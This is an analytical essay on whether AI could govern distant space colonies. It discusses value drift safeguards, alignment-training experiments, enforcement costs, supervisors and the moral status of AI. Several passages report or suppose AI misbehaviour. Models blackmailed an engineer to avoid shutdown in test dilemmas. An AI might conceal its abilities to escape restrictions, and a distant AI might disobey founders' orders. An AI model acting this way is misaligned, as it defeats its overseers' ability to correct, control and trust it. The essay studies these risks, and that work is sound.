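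An AI might avoid this if it kept its goals separate from everything else it knew, for example as an explicit formula. But people's values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, and Forethought thinks AGI could be the same. Even a separate formula has to refer to things in the world, and the AI may come to see those things differently. If the formula mentions "residents", the AI will have to decide whether frozen embryos count.

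An AI would not face some of the pressures that change people, such as hunger, ageing and the wish to fit in. Forethought thinks drift in an AI's purposes might be exceptionally rare. Since nobody can be sure, it sets out several precautions an institution could take.

The simplest safeguard is to reset an AI to a tested state before its purposes have had time to change. This works well for short, repetitive jobs such as checking air filters. It works badly for a teacher, who would forget the children at every reset. The colony could give the teacher written notes about each child, but the notes would also bring back some of the experience that might have changed it. For jobs like this, Forethought proposes that less experienced AIs supervise and retest the one that does the work. They might not understand all its decisions, but they could block a catastrophic one.

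For rare and serious decisions, the colony could start up a copy of the AI exactly as it was at launch, explain the situation and ask for its judgement. After 300 years, the explanation would be long, and whoever wrote it could influence the answer. Forethought suggests briefing several copies separately, with the evidence in a different order each time, and letting them compare their conclusions. If their judgement depends on the order, something has gone wrong. This process would be too slow for an emergency. Copies that learn little about the colony may also judge badly, but teaching them more may change them in the same way it changed the working AI.

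Voting can remove drift that is more or less random. If one AI in twenty decides to seal the airlocks, the other nineteen outvote it. But voting doesn't help if forty years of accident reports have persuaded all twenty, because the reports, like a bug in the comparison program, affect every voter in the same way. Voting can also suppress good ideas. In the earlier example of a workshop sealant that killed the colony's crops, the first AI to suspect the sealant might have been outvoted.

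An institution could go further and keep its AIs away from anything that tends to change their values. Forethought describes weak AI systems that would recognise a troublesome argument and stop the main systems from reading it. If the argument bore on a decision, the institution would settle for a worse option that was certain not to be disastrous. It could also halt progress in philosophy, or in technology as well, to prevent new kinds of problems from arising. Each of these steps makes the colony less able to adapt. An AI that avoids an argument can't find out whether it is right, and a colony at Alpha Centauri that stopped doing research might never learn to make pumps from the local ores. Forethought thinks purely technological progress is unlikely to change values much, so a colony could perhaps keep studying ores and leave moral philosophy alone, although a colony that raised children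 would face moral questions every day.

These precautions depend on tests, and an AI can pass a test without being safe in situations that the testers can't reproduce. Nobody could simulate fifty years of colony life each time an AI learned a new skill. Forethought therefore hopes for tools that would let supervisors look for goals and intentions in an AI's internal computations. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic's researchers now want such tools for present models. Reading what a model writes while it reasons has been one of the main ways to check on it, but newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models.

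Forethought concludes that an institution with AGI could more likely than not eliminate almost any internal drift it wanted to. It is more confident about storing goals accurately than about aligning AI and keeping it aligned, and it admits that it has not identified every possible source of drift. Forethought is arguing about what is feasible with enough investment, and it partly assumes that the institution dominates its surroundings and can use slow, wasteful methods. A new colony would have few computers and a lot of work to do. Copies of the AI can take turns on the same machine, so voting need not add much mass, but twenty votes take twenty times as much computing as one.

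Distance also makes it harder for AIs to interpret their goals consistently. Forethought would prefer one central group of AIs to interpret a complicated goal, and all the others to consult it when unsure. A colony on Mars could consult such a group on Earth about anything that could wait a few hours, but a colony at Alpha Centauri would need its own interpreters. Forethought does not expect separate interpreters to cause serious divergence if each expedition starts with stable values. It suggests that settlers carry an agreed procedure for resolving any differences when they meet again.

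### Preserving mistakes

A colony that reliably preserves its founders' aims also preserves their mistakes. Forethought acknowledges that locking in bad values could be a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. It sees more promise in institutions that allow change only through a few processes their founders endorse, such as democratic votes and moral reflection. For example, a colony's founders could let residents amend the rules by a two-thirds majority and protect everything else, including the voting system, against drift.

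The colony would then have to tell reflection apart from drift, which is difficult. One of Forethought's tests is to give a less informed copy of the AI a fair summary of the AI's new view. If the copy is confident that the new view breaks a rule it never wanted broken, the AI has probably drifted. But suppose the founders banned children from leaving the habitat, and an AI that has raised three generations of them concludes that the ban is cruel. The copy, which has never met a child, would see only a broken rule and report drift. The founders might have agreed with the AI if they had seen what it saw, but the test can't show whether the AI was right to change its mind.

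Forethought also raises the possibility that AIs with very different starting values would come to agree if they all thought about ethics for long enough. If so, a colony could keep mistaken values only by refusing to think about them. Nobody knows whether the AIs would agree, so founders can't rely on this to correct their errors.

Founders of a colony near Earth have more time to decide which of the AI's aims to make permanent. As Forethought notes, an institution can be designed to stay stable for a few decades at first, then made more stable as people become surer of its values. On Mars, people could revise an AI's aims for generations before making them permanent. For an interstellar mission, they would have to decide before launch which later changes the AI should accept and from whom.

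### Whether the purposes would be right at departure

Resets and unaltered copies bring back the aims the AI had when it left. If those aims were wrong, every reset would restore the error, and the unaltered copies would approve of it because they have the same aims. The founders would therefore need to be confident about the AI before launch, including how it would behave in places nobody had trained it for.

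An experiment at Anthropic shows that some training carries over to new situations. In an earlier study, AI models from several companies had sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, and some had blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used these dilemmas as a test in *Teaching Claude Why*. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar cases in which the AI behaved well, but this lowered its rate of bad behaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. The rate fell to about 3 per cent when the training examples also included the AI's ethical reasons, and to about 1 per cent with a much larger set of such examples.

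They then tried less direct examples, in which a human user faced an ethical problem and the AI gave thoughtful advice. The AI had no dilemma of its own and took no action beyond talking. These examples worked as well as the large set of test-like cases, with only a twenty-eighth as much text. They also gave the best overall score on a separate, broader assessment of the model's behaviour. The quality of the advice was crucial. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why, and without that step the rate of bad behaviour was 19 per cent.

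Another drawback of training on cases like the test was that it improved results on the test but not on the separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained partly in this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model. Colony founders could easily make the same mistake by training an AI on every emergency they could think of and then testing it on similar ones. The AI would do well, but the founders would learn little about how it would handle emergencies they had not thought of.

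Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the models misbehaved partly because they treated the test as the start of a dramatic story. A model may fall back on what it learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AI, when its safety training doesn't cover a situation. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than its own. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, though the stories were not about blackmail. This matters for an AI in charge of a distant colony because most of what people have written about such AIs is science fiction, and in much of it the AI turns on the crew. The founders might therefore do well to write stories in which such an AI behaves well, and train theirs on them.

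Other results are less encouraging. Lindsey reports that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The same update mentions that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions that were not allowed. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated an OpenAI experiment in which training for traits such as truthfulness improved a model's behaviour more widely. They got the same result with one open model but much weaker results with others, possibly because their training data were not good enough for those models or newer models had less room to improve.

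These findings are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found training methods that carry over better than the obvious one, and Lindsey describes how alignment training often turns out in general. Neither lets founders predict how far a particular AI's good behaviour will extend. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard this could be to judge from the alignment training alone. Two models given identical alignment training adopted different values because they had earlier been trained on different documents about how they should behave.

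Kutasov and colleagues don't claim to have solved the problem. They worked mostly with small and medium-sized models, and they say their audits can't rule out situations in which Claude would choose a catastrophic action. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, judged most current language models to be "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. An AI able to run a colony alone would be one of those future models.

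Poor generalisation could also look like value drift. The AI that learned to value the reactor's output over the residents' lives might run the colony well for sixty years before it refused a necessary shutdown. People on Earth might conclude that its aims had changed, although they had been the same since before launch. Resetting it would achieve nothing, so the founders would have to retrain it or compel it to obey, and compulsion has its own drawbacks.

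The best available test might be to let the AI run a colony on the Moon for some decades first. It would face unscripted breakdowns, and people could study whether its aims changed. But the AI would know that controllers on Earth could still step in, so good behaviour there would be weaker evidence of what it would do at Alpha Centauri, where nobody could intervene for years.

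## Greater intelligence against the cost of making it serve

If an AI's aims differ from those of the colony's founders, the founders can still try to make it do the work. They might check its reports against separate sensors and bar it from the reactor controls unless a second system agrees, which would slow repairs. Enforcement cost is what it takes to keep a system doing work it would not otherwise choose. It includes monitoring, restrictions, lost output and the expected losses from the AI disobeying anyway.

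A more able AI needs less help, so it suits a distant colony better. But if its goals differ from the founders', greater ability also makes it harder for them to check its work or make it comply. For example, if a simple controller runs the reactor too hot, anyone who reads the temperature log can see it. An AI that can redesign the reactor could also write a convincing engineering case for the higher temperature, and reviewers might need months to find the flaw.

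Distance makes both sides of the dilemma worse. The farther a colony is from Earth, the more its AI has to rely on its own judgement, and the later its supervisors learn what it has done.

### An illustration with assumed numbers

Simple formulas make the trade-off easier to follow. Nobody has measured any of the quantities in them, so the numbers here are only an illustration. Let q be the AI's ability on an arbitrary scale. Suppose an AI of ability q produces value worth 20√q to its founders and costs kq to enforce, where k is the enforcement cost per unit of ability. The founders' net gain is

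N(q) = 20√q − kq

Because of the square root, each extra unit of ability adds less value than the one before, as it would if a colony had only so many problems that called for a brilliant AI. An extra unit adds about 10/√q to the value and k to the cost. The founders do best where the two are equal, at

q = (10/k)²

If k is 1, the best ability is 100. The AI then produces 200 and costs 100, which leaves a gain of 100. If k is 2, the best ability is 25. The AI then produces 100 and costs 50, which leaves a gain of 50. Doubling k cuts the best ability to a quarter and the gain to a half.

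When enforcement is costly, the founders therefore do better with a less able AI, but it may not be able to run the colony. Suppose the colony needs an AI with an ability of at least 50. An AI at that level produces about 141 and costs 50 × k, so it is worth sending only when k is below about 2.8. When k is between 1.4 and 2.8, the founders would prefer a less able AI but have to send one with an ability of 50. At k = 2, this reduces their gain from 50 to about 41. If the ship also cost 30 on the same scale, the AI would be worth sending only when k was below about 2.2.

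Alignment lowers k and distance raises it, so let k = m × d, where m is the mismatch between the AI's aims and the founders', and d is how much harder distance makes enforcement. If their aims match exactly, m is zero and enforcement costs nothing. The table assumes that more distant colonies have a higher d and also need a more able AI. The highest k at which a colony is worth founding is 20/√q, so the highest m is 20/(d√q).

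| Location | Ability needed (assumed) | d (assumed) | Highest k | Highest m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 10 | 1 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Mars | 50 | 2 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Alpha Centauri | 200 | 8 | 1.4 | 0.18 |

On these assumptions, the mismatch in an AI sent to Alpha Centauri has to be about 36 times smaller than in one sent to the Moon. Harder enforcement accounts for a factor of 8, and the greater ability the colony needs accounts for a factor of about 4.5. Other assumptions would change these factors, but both effects would still require a smaller mismatch for Alpha Centauri.

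The formula also assumes that enough spending on control will always make the AI obey. Above some level of ability, an AI might get around every restriction the founders could devise, however much they spent. Suppose that level is 40 and the colony needs an AI at 50. With k at only 0.1, the formula gives a gain of 136, but the founders would have no control over the AI and could lose the whole colony. They could not safely find the limit by testing increasingly able AIs, because the first clear sign of passing it might be an AI they could not stop.

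Gans (2018) argues in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* that economists' usual remedies for delegation problems would similarly fail against a superintelligence, because they are imperfect in theory and in practice and so can't eliminate large risks. The only remedy Gans considers certain is to take away the agent's power to act, which for a superintelligence means never creating the problem.

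### Whether clever agents cost more to control

The model produces a dilemma because it assumes that enforcement cost grows faster than value, which not everyone would accept. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has worried that automated companies and law enforcement systems might one day stop serving people, and that people might be unable to recover. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this scenario does not fit what economists know about agency failures. In economists' models, an agent can earn "agency rents", extra gains it gets because the principal can't see everything it knows and does.

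In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, Armstrong quotes Hanson's example of a twelve-year-old king or queen looking for agents to help run the kingdom. Hanson thinks it is far from obvious that a smarter agent would leave the child worse off on average.

If a colony's AI behaved like the agents in these models, it might keep a share of the output. Suppose it diverts 30 per cent to its own projects, however able it is. The founders then keep 14√q, which is 140 at an ability of 100 and 280 at 400. They would always want a more able AI and would face no dilemma. The dilemma depends on whether a more able AI would also take a larger share, or take everything.

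In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson see similarities between AI alignment and the problems economists study, but conclude that economists' findings don't transfer easily. Few of the models include an agent more intelligent than its principal, and small changes in the assumptions can change the results. Agency rents are also too narrow a measure of AI risk, because they leave out much of what people fear.

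This leaves Hanson's question open, since a shortage of models with very clever agents does not show that such agents are dangerous. But a child monarch has some protection that a colony's founders might lack, because other advisers can expose a dishonest regent and soldiers can refuse to obey one. In a distant colony, one AI might control the robots, the air supply and the only radio. Hanson's argument therefore seems more convincing for a lunar colony with several AIs and regular inspections than for a colony at another star.

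### What forced labour suggests about compulsion

Economists have studied what it cost masters under slavery and serfdom to make unwilling people work. Their research explains when masters profited from coercion, which has no bearing on how wrong it was.

*Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective* (Fenoaltea, 1984) distinguishes work that mainly takes effort from work that mainly takes care. A threat can make someone carry more stone. But as Dari-Mattiacci summarises the argument in *Slavery and Freedom*, the prospect of pain also makes people anxious and therefore careless, so rewards work better for tasks that need care. At the silver mines of Potosí, in what is now Bolivia, forced workers carried and ground the ore, while the skilled men who cut it from the seam were all free.

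Fenoaltea also compares how much valuable property a careless worker could ruin. In the American South, each enslaved worker used about $200 worth of animals, buildings and other property that needed careful handling, or about a quarter of the average price of a slave. In a Roman vineyard, the vines and other improvements one worker could tend cost about five times the worker's own price. A space colony would be an extreme case, since nearly everything in it is expensive equipment that carelessness could destroy, and the residents need that equipment to breathe.

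Dari-Mattiacci explains the same pattern by how easily a master can tell whether a job has been done. When it is easy, the master can rely on threats and seldom has to carry them out. When the job is complicated, masters often misjudge it, so they need harsher threats to get the same effect and punish more people who did nothing wrong, which also damages their own investment. Roman masters therefore tended to reward the slaves who ran businesses for them, and some of those slaves became free and rich.

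Suppose a colony's founders reset the AI whenever its records seem to show disobedience, and the AI always obeys. Over 1,000 reviews, they will reset it needlessly ten times if they misread one record in 100, and 200 times if they misread one in five. Each reset will erase experience that the colony needs. Founders who have only brief, delayed summaries will make more of these mistakes. On Dari-Mattiacci's account, they should rely more on rewards, though whether anyone can reward an AI is a separate question.

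*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) models coercion mathematically. An employer first spends money on "guns", which stand for any means of coercion, from armed guards to confiscated identity papers. The employer then offers terms, and the worker accepts or refuses. A worker who refuses gets an outside option worth ū but suffers harm g, so refusing is worth ū − g. The worker therefore accepts any terms at least that good.

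For example, suppose a worker's outside option is worth 10, and the worker needs another 4 to make up for the effort of working. Without coercion, the employer has to pay 14. If the employer can use guns to inflict a harm of 6 on a worker who refuses, refusing is worth only 4, so a wage of 8 is enough. The employer saves 6 in wages and the worker loses 6, but the employer also has to pay for the guns, so the two together are worse off. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that in their model, coercion always raises effort and lowers total welfare.

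In the model, the employer buys fewer guns when the worker has a better outside option, even though guns help keep the worker from leaving. The employer pays wages only when the work succeeds, so guns save the most money on workers who try hard and succeed often. It costs more to get high effort from someone with good alternatives, so the employer settles for less effort and saves less by buying guns.

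For a colony's AI, the outside option is whatever it could achieve by ignoring its founders. On the Moon, that might be very little, because the colony would still need chips from Earth and engineers could land and shut the AI down. At Alpha Centauri, where the colony makes everything itself, the AI could keep the entire colony. Greater ability raises both this outside option and the value of the AI's work to the founders. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, an employer coerces more if the value of the work grows faster, and less if the outside option does. Near Earth, greater ability would probably raise the value of the work more. Far away, it might raise the outside option more, so the founders would gain less from coercion where they needed the most able AI.

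Coerced workers can also gain by becoming less useful. Skills that matter only to their current employer give the employer more reason to coerce them, so they neglect those skills and learn ones that would help them elsewhere. They even have a reason to sabotage the employer's equipment. Acemoglu and Wolitzky give this as another reason why coercion is rare in careful work, which often requires skills specific to one workplace. If every new skill brought an AI more restrictions, it would have a reason to conceal how well it could run the colony's reactor.

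### Where the comparison with enslaved people breaks down

Fenoaltea's explanation depends on anxiety, which an AI may not have. If it doesn't, threats might not make it careless, but they might not motivate it either. Dari-Mattiacci's explanation requires only that the founders misjudge what the AI did, and Acemoglu and Wolitzky's account of sabotage requires only that the AI's aims differ from the founders'. These two explanations apply more readily to an AI, whether or not it feels anything.

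Enslaved people also had families and aims of their own, and their masters forced them to work against those aims. An AI gets its aims from training, so its makers can try to remove the conflict before any enforcement is necessary. This may be the most hopeful difference for founders, but creating a mind that wants to serve also raises moral questions.

Other differences make an AI harder to compel. Laws, courts and patrols backed slaveholders, and the people they enslaved were no more intelligent than the slaveholders and could not copy themselves. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, the worker has no control over the guns, but a colony's AI would maintain the equipment used to coerce it, including any circuit meant to shut it down.

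### The ruler that stays at home

A superintelligence might face the same dilemma when it delegates to other AIs. *Would the need for control limit a superintelligent rational agent's expansion*, a question on a forum for designing imaginary worlds, describes a superintelligent "Ruler" that controls its home civilisation and is considering expanding to other stars. The Ruler would have to build intelligent deputies and let them act alone, with more freedom the farther away they were and the more complex their work.

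The Ruler could make its deputies less intelligent than itself, but this might not protect it for long. The questioner supposes that human-level intelligence is enough to create a superintelligence, so a deputy at that level could build a rival. An enemy could also jam the signals between the Ruler and a deputy, leaving the deputy to make wartime decisions without orders. In return for these risks, the Ruler would gain almost nothing for perhaps hundreds of millions of years. The questioner concludes that a rational Ruler would normally stay within the region it could watch directly and stop everyone else from leaving. If most advanced civilisations ended up with such a Ruler, that might explain why we see no aliens.

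Hanson makes a similar argument about governments in *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*. A strong world government that had controlled overpopulation and value drift might ban interstellar colonies, because a single independent one could undo its work. The risk of a failure grows with the number of colonies. If each colony has an independent 99 per cent chance of staying within the rules, the chance that all of them do is 37 per cent for 100 colonies and below 1 per cent for 500.

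Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together with communication delays of up to about three months, the time a ship took to sail from England to Australia in the nineteenth century. A message to Alpha Centauri would take almost 18 times as long. The comparison is rough because nobody knows how quickly control weakens as the delay grows, and because those empires governed through people, whose loyalties their rulers could not design.

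The argument for staying at home is strongest if a disloyal colony could come back and attack. Founders who lost contact with a colony would lose only what they had invested in it, and they might accept that risk for a small seed factory. The questioner also concedes that a Ruler might expand if it cared about something more than its own power and security. Staying at home is also risky because another civilisation may already be expanding. Hanson grants that a ban on expansion would put a civilisation at a great disadvantage if the two ever met, but he thinks such a meeting might be a billion years away and would matter little compared with more immediate worries.

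A government could also expand without delegating much. *Governments might prefer bringing resources back*, a forum post, points out that a government loses direct control of resources it leaves with agents at another star, so it might prefer to ship the resources home. Limited machines might be able to do this, in which case the government would not need an AI capable of running a civilisation.

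Gans reaches a result like the forum questioner's with a formal model in which any agent can take everything from weaker agents. An AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible would need more power to seize the world's resources. Gans assumes that it can gain power only by switching on a second AI that specialises in gaining power. The second AI would become stronger than the first and would want the resources for itself. The paperclip AI can foresee this, so it never switches on the second AI.

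This result fails if the first AI can make itself more powerful without a specialist. It also fails if the second AI has the same goals as the first, since Gans defines a control problem as one between agents with different interests. A ruler could therefore avoid the problem with deputies that share its goals.

### Copies with the same goal

An AI might get such deputies by copying itself. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Wei Dai (2019) argues that companies tend to stop growing at some point because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number. This is partly because people want different things, so they withhold information, compete for promotion and need monitoring. If a company's workers were all AGIs aligned to its chief executive, almost all the costs of differing values would disappear. Dai sees no reason, on efficiency grounds alone, why copies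 of one AGI should not run an entire economy.

*What fully automated firms will look like* applies the idea to Google. AI copies of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would replace the company's 30,000 middle managers and review every piece of work with the same aims. In a colony, one copy of an AI could run the mine, another the reactor and a third the school. The mining copy would have no reason to exaggerate how much power it needed, so the others would not have to check whether its requests were honest.

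Copies of an AI share a goal only if that goal is about something other than the AI itself. Two copies that both want the residents to stay alive want the same thing, but if each wants as much power as possible for itself, they become rivals as soon as the second one starts up. The forum questioner suggests that an AI ruler with purely external goals might be willing to release copies of itself. But the copies would receive different information and judge it separately, so they could come into conflict even with the same goal.

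The mining copy might detect that a tunnel will flood unless the pumps run all night, while the reactor copy detects that a cooling pipe is about to crack. Both have the goal of keeping the residents safe, but each would have the other use less power. Within a colony, they can exchange their evidence in seconds and agree on how to divide the power, but copies at different stars would wait years for an answer and by then might have learned enough to interpret the goal differently.

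Dai's argument answers the Ruler's problem well, but it answers the problem of human founders much less well. Copying makes it easier for an AI to delegate to other AIs, but it doesn't help with the first delegation, in which people hand the colony to an AI whose aims may differ from theirs. If that AI is misaligned, its copies will cooperate just as smoothly towards a goal the founders didn't want.

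Copies might even be harder to control than a group of different AIs. Human conspirators have to worry that one of them will confess, and a supervisor can reward a confession. Copies with the same external goal would have little reason to betray one another. The founders' k could therefore rise as the AI's costs of delegation fell.

### An AI that wants the task

The simplest way out of the dilemma is an AI that wants to do the work. In the model, m then falls towards zero, k falls with it, and a more able AI is always better. Forethought thinks AGI might eventually be a far more reliable delegate than a person, because its makers could design it to pursue only one goal, while almost any human governor would also want status or survival.

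The founders would still have to find out whether they had succeeded. They can't observe m directly, so they will spend on monitoring according to how worried they are. If an AI of ability 50 wants exactly what they want, but they can't rule out a serious mismatch and so treat k as 2, they will pay 100 for enforcement that does nothing useful. Better methods for testing an AI or examining its internal workings would save them money even if the AI stayed the same.

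An AI that shares the founders' aims might also accept correction without being forced to. Gans describes a model by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) in which an AI can choose whether to let a person keep control of its off-switch. If the AI wants what the person wants, it may leave the switch alone, because the person may know something it doesn't. Someone who tries to switch it off has probably seen a problem, and switching off then serves the AI's aims too.

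That reason gets weaker with distance. If a colony at Alpha Centauri reports on a new mine and people on Earth order it to close, the order will arrive nearly nine years after the report. By then, the AI will have years of newer data from the mine, and it might reasonably conclude that people on Earth would have decided differently if they had seen it. A well-aligned AI could therefore disobey an order because it wanted what the founders wanted, and reviewers would have trouble telling whether that was its real reason or an excuse.

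Founders could ask more narrowly for an AI that wants to obey certain orders even when it thinks they are mistaken. They would then have to accept the damage from orders that really were mistaken, which would be more common with a longer communication delay. At Alpha Centauri, it might be sensible to limit such orders to a few acts that can wait, such as launching another starship. The AI might also stop wanting to obey these orders over the centuries.

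### Many narrow systems

The engineer Eric Drexler proposes in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people could get the benefits of very capable AI from many services, each with a limited task, without building a single general agent with its own goals. A colony could have one system to design pumps and another to schedule repairs. Neither would need information about the colony's purpose, so neither would have much reason to take it over.

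In the numerical model, enforcement cost is proportional to ability, so dividing the work among several systems does not by itself reduce the total. Ten systems with an ability of 10 cost 10k each to enforce, or 100k in total, the same as one system with an ability of 100. If enforcement cost instead grows with the square of ability, as kq²/100, the single system still costs 100k, but the ten cost k each, or 10k in total. Dividing the work would then cut the enforcement cost by 90%, provided the ten systems could do the same work as the one. Narrow systems also help if enforcement stops working above some level of ability, since each can stay below it.

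Some problems fall between the narrow systems' tasks. When the workshop's new sealant killed the crops, no system had the job of connecting the two. A colony near Earth could leave such problems to people, but a distant one would need a coordinator with general ability. If the coordinator needed an ability of 50, it would add 25k under the squared formula, bringing the total to 35k, still well below 100k. However, the founders would once again depend on an AI able to run the colony, and they would gain only if they could restrict it to acting through the narrow systems.

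The systems would also have to delegate to one another. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba et al., 2026) argues that economists' ideas about delegation apply when one language model gives work to another as well as when a person gives work to a model. The model doing the work has information the other lacks, and it may have acquired goals of its own, such as self-preservation. The paper uses the term "agency loss" for the gap between what whoever delegated the work intended and what the system does. For example, a coordinator might rely entirely on the mining system's reports of how much ore is left. If training had rewarded the mining system for keeping its drills busy, it might overstate the amount.

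Drexler's proposal would nonetheless make some of these problems easier to manage. The founders would know what each narrow system had learned to maximise, so they could predict how the mining system's reports might be wrong and send a survey robot to check. With one general AI, they would have to guess at its aims first. But ten systems form 45 pairs that might interact badly, and people would need to design and test many of those interactions before launch. Copies of a single aligned AI would avoid much of this work, which is why Dai's argument favours them. The choice depends on whether the founders are more confident that they can align one general AI or that they can foresee how many limited ones will behave together.

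### Supervisors on site

Distance makes enforcement harder mainly by separating colonies from their supervisors, so founders could send an AI supervisor with the colony. Forethought's "nightwatchman" proposal applies this idea on a much larger scale. It would require every probe that leaves the solar system to carry a superintelligent AI that enforces a short list of rules. The nightwatchman would monitor the colony's industry and its creation of new superintelligent AIs, remain powerful enough to win any conflict, and let no probe leave for another star without a copy of itself.

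The nightwatchman is meant to prevent a few terrible acts, such as seizing other people's star systems or creating astronomical amounts of suffering, and otherwise to leave the colony alone. A supervisor can stop the colony's AI from building a weapon more easily than it can make the AI teach children well. The nightwatchman would therefore reduce the expected losses from disobedience, which are one part of enforcement cost, but might do little to improve the quality of the AI's work.

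A supervisor would also need enforcement of its own. Suppose the colony needs an AI with an ability of 50, and k, the cost per unit of ability, is 4. The AI would produce 141 but cost 200, so the founders would not send it. A supervisor that cut k to 1.5 would reduce the cost to 75 and leave a gain of about 66, before the cost of the supervisor. If the supervisor's own k is 2, one with an ability of 30 would cost 60 and make the colony just worth founding, but one with an ability of 40 would cost 80, which is more than the gain.

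An on-site supervisor therefore helps if supervising takes much less ability than running the colony, or if the supervisor is easier to align. Both are plausible, since checking a reactor design is often easier than producing one, and designers have fewer aims to get right in a supervisor with a short list of prohibitions than in an AI that runs a colony. But experiments so far suggest that weaker systems can only partly oversee stronger ones, and less reliably as the gap in ability grows.

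Forethought avoids the gap by making the nightwatchman stronger than anything it watches. The founders then have to trust the most powerful AI in the colony completely, because nothing there could stop it. Forethought wants the expected number of failures across all colonies and all time to be far below one. With a million colonies, each nightwatchman would need a lifetime chance of failure far below one in a million. Forethought hopes for backups, error correction and software with mathematically proven properties. It says it would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only their narrow rules.

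Making all the nightwatchmen identical would expose every colony to the same flaw. Different designs would avoid this, but each new design is another chance to make a mistake, and one failed nightwatchman might be enough for a disaster. A single colony faces a similar choice. A supervisor copied from the AI in charge would share any mistaken aims that AI had. One trained separately would be more likely to object, but its makers would have to align two AIs.

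## Whether an AI may be made to serve, and whether it could be paid instead

An AI that wanted to run the colony would be the easiest to supervise. But if people can wrong an AI, the founders also have to ask whether they may create a mind for that purpose, and what they would owe it for its work.

### What would give an AI moral claims

A being has moral status if it matters, at least to some extent, for its own sake. A pump has no moral status, so smashing one wrongs the residents who need the water but not the pump itself. Bales (2024) says in *Against Willing Servitude* that humans and many animals have moral status and that some future AIs might too.

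One possible ground for moral concern is experience. A being is conscious if it has experiences, and sentient if some of them feel good or bad. If a colony's AI were sentient, running it on failing hardware might hurt it, even if it never thought more than an hour ahead.

Preferences are another possible basis for moral status. If an AI wanted to finish a map of the planet, stopping it would set back something it cared about. DeGrazia (2022), in *Robots with Moral Status?*, bases moral status on interests. Petersen (2007), in *The ethics of robot servitude*, suspects that serious moral claims begin with the ability to learn, because a learner has to compare how it "wants" things to be with how they seem to be. On that view, the claims grow gradually as the learning becomes more sophisticated.

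Kantian philosophers instead base moral status on autonomy, the capacity to direct one's own life. An AI would be autonomous if it could reflect on its long-term interests and see itself as a member of a moral community. In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020) assume that, whichever approach is right, human-like moral status also requires consciousness, or at least the potential for it.

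Nobody can say with confidence whether present AI systems meet any of these conditions. Theories of consciousness range from those on which even subatomic particles are slightly conscious to those on which cognitively sophisticated humans are the only conscious things on Earth. According to Bales, many people think it unlikely that current AIs matter morally, but some philosophers disagree. In *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, Schwitzgebel (2025) does not expect anyone to work out within twenty years what grounds moral standing or how to detect it in a machine, and calls even a century optimistic.

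The behaviour of AI models doesn't show whether they have feelings. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) cites experiments in which existing models resisted attempts to change their goals, so the models at least act as if they had preferences. But they learned from text written by people, and would probably talk about feelings whether or not they had any. When Anthropic's researchers trained a model to resort to blackmail less often, they could measure how its behaviour changed, but not whether it felt any differently.

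Because of this uncertainty, Schwitzgebel and Garza advise against creating any AI whose claim to human-like status is unclear. People who created one might let five humans die in a fire to save six robots that feel nothing, or they might enslave beings who deserve as much consideration as humans do. Bryson (2010), in *Robots Should Be Slaves*, also thinks it wrong to build robots to which we would owe personhood, though she thinks it right to own robots as servants. Founders could follow this advice by using narrow programs to run a mining outpost. The advice might rule out a seedship, because nobody knows how to build an AI that can raise children and be sure that it feels nothing.

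If the founders went ahead and the AI did have such claims, having made it would not reduce their duties to it. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) argue in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* that having made it would probably add to those duties.

### Forcing a mind and designing a willing one

Suppose an AI would rather study the planet's oceans, but keeps mining because the colony's founders will reset it if it stops. If the AI is a person in the moral sense, this is slavery. Even Petersen, who defends robot servants, grants that slavery would be wrong.

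Petersen also condemns replacing a person's existing desires with servile ones. If founders discovered sixty years into a mission that their AI had the wrong aims, and the AI were a person, they could not rightly force it to obey or retrain it against its will. The problem might arise even before launch. Bales notes that machine learning could amount to brainwashing if it changes desires the AI already has.

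Petersen defends creating an AI that wants the work from the start. Petersen starts from the idea that intelligence is skill in pursuing goals, whatever those goals are. Evolution made people enjoy sugar, and a designer could make an AI enjoy clean laundry or a well-sealed airlock just as much. Similarly, people bred retrievers to love fetching, and throwing a ball for a retriever does not wrong it. Sealing airlocks is a harmless thing to want, and an AI that wants to do it is not working against its will.

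An obvious objection is that designing an AI to serve takes away its freedom. Petersen (2011), in *Designing People to Serve*, answers by imagining a "Person-o-Matic" that can make any kind of person. In this thought experiment, evolution produces people who love nothing more than helping others, and the machine makes a molecular duplicate of one of them. Petersen argues that if the evolved person is free, the duplicate must be free too, since the two differ only in how they came to exist.

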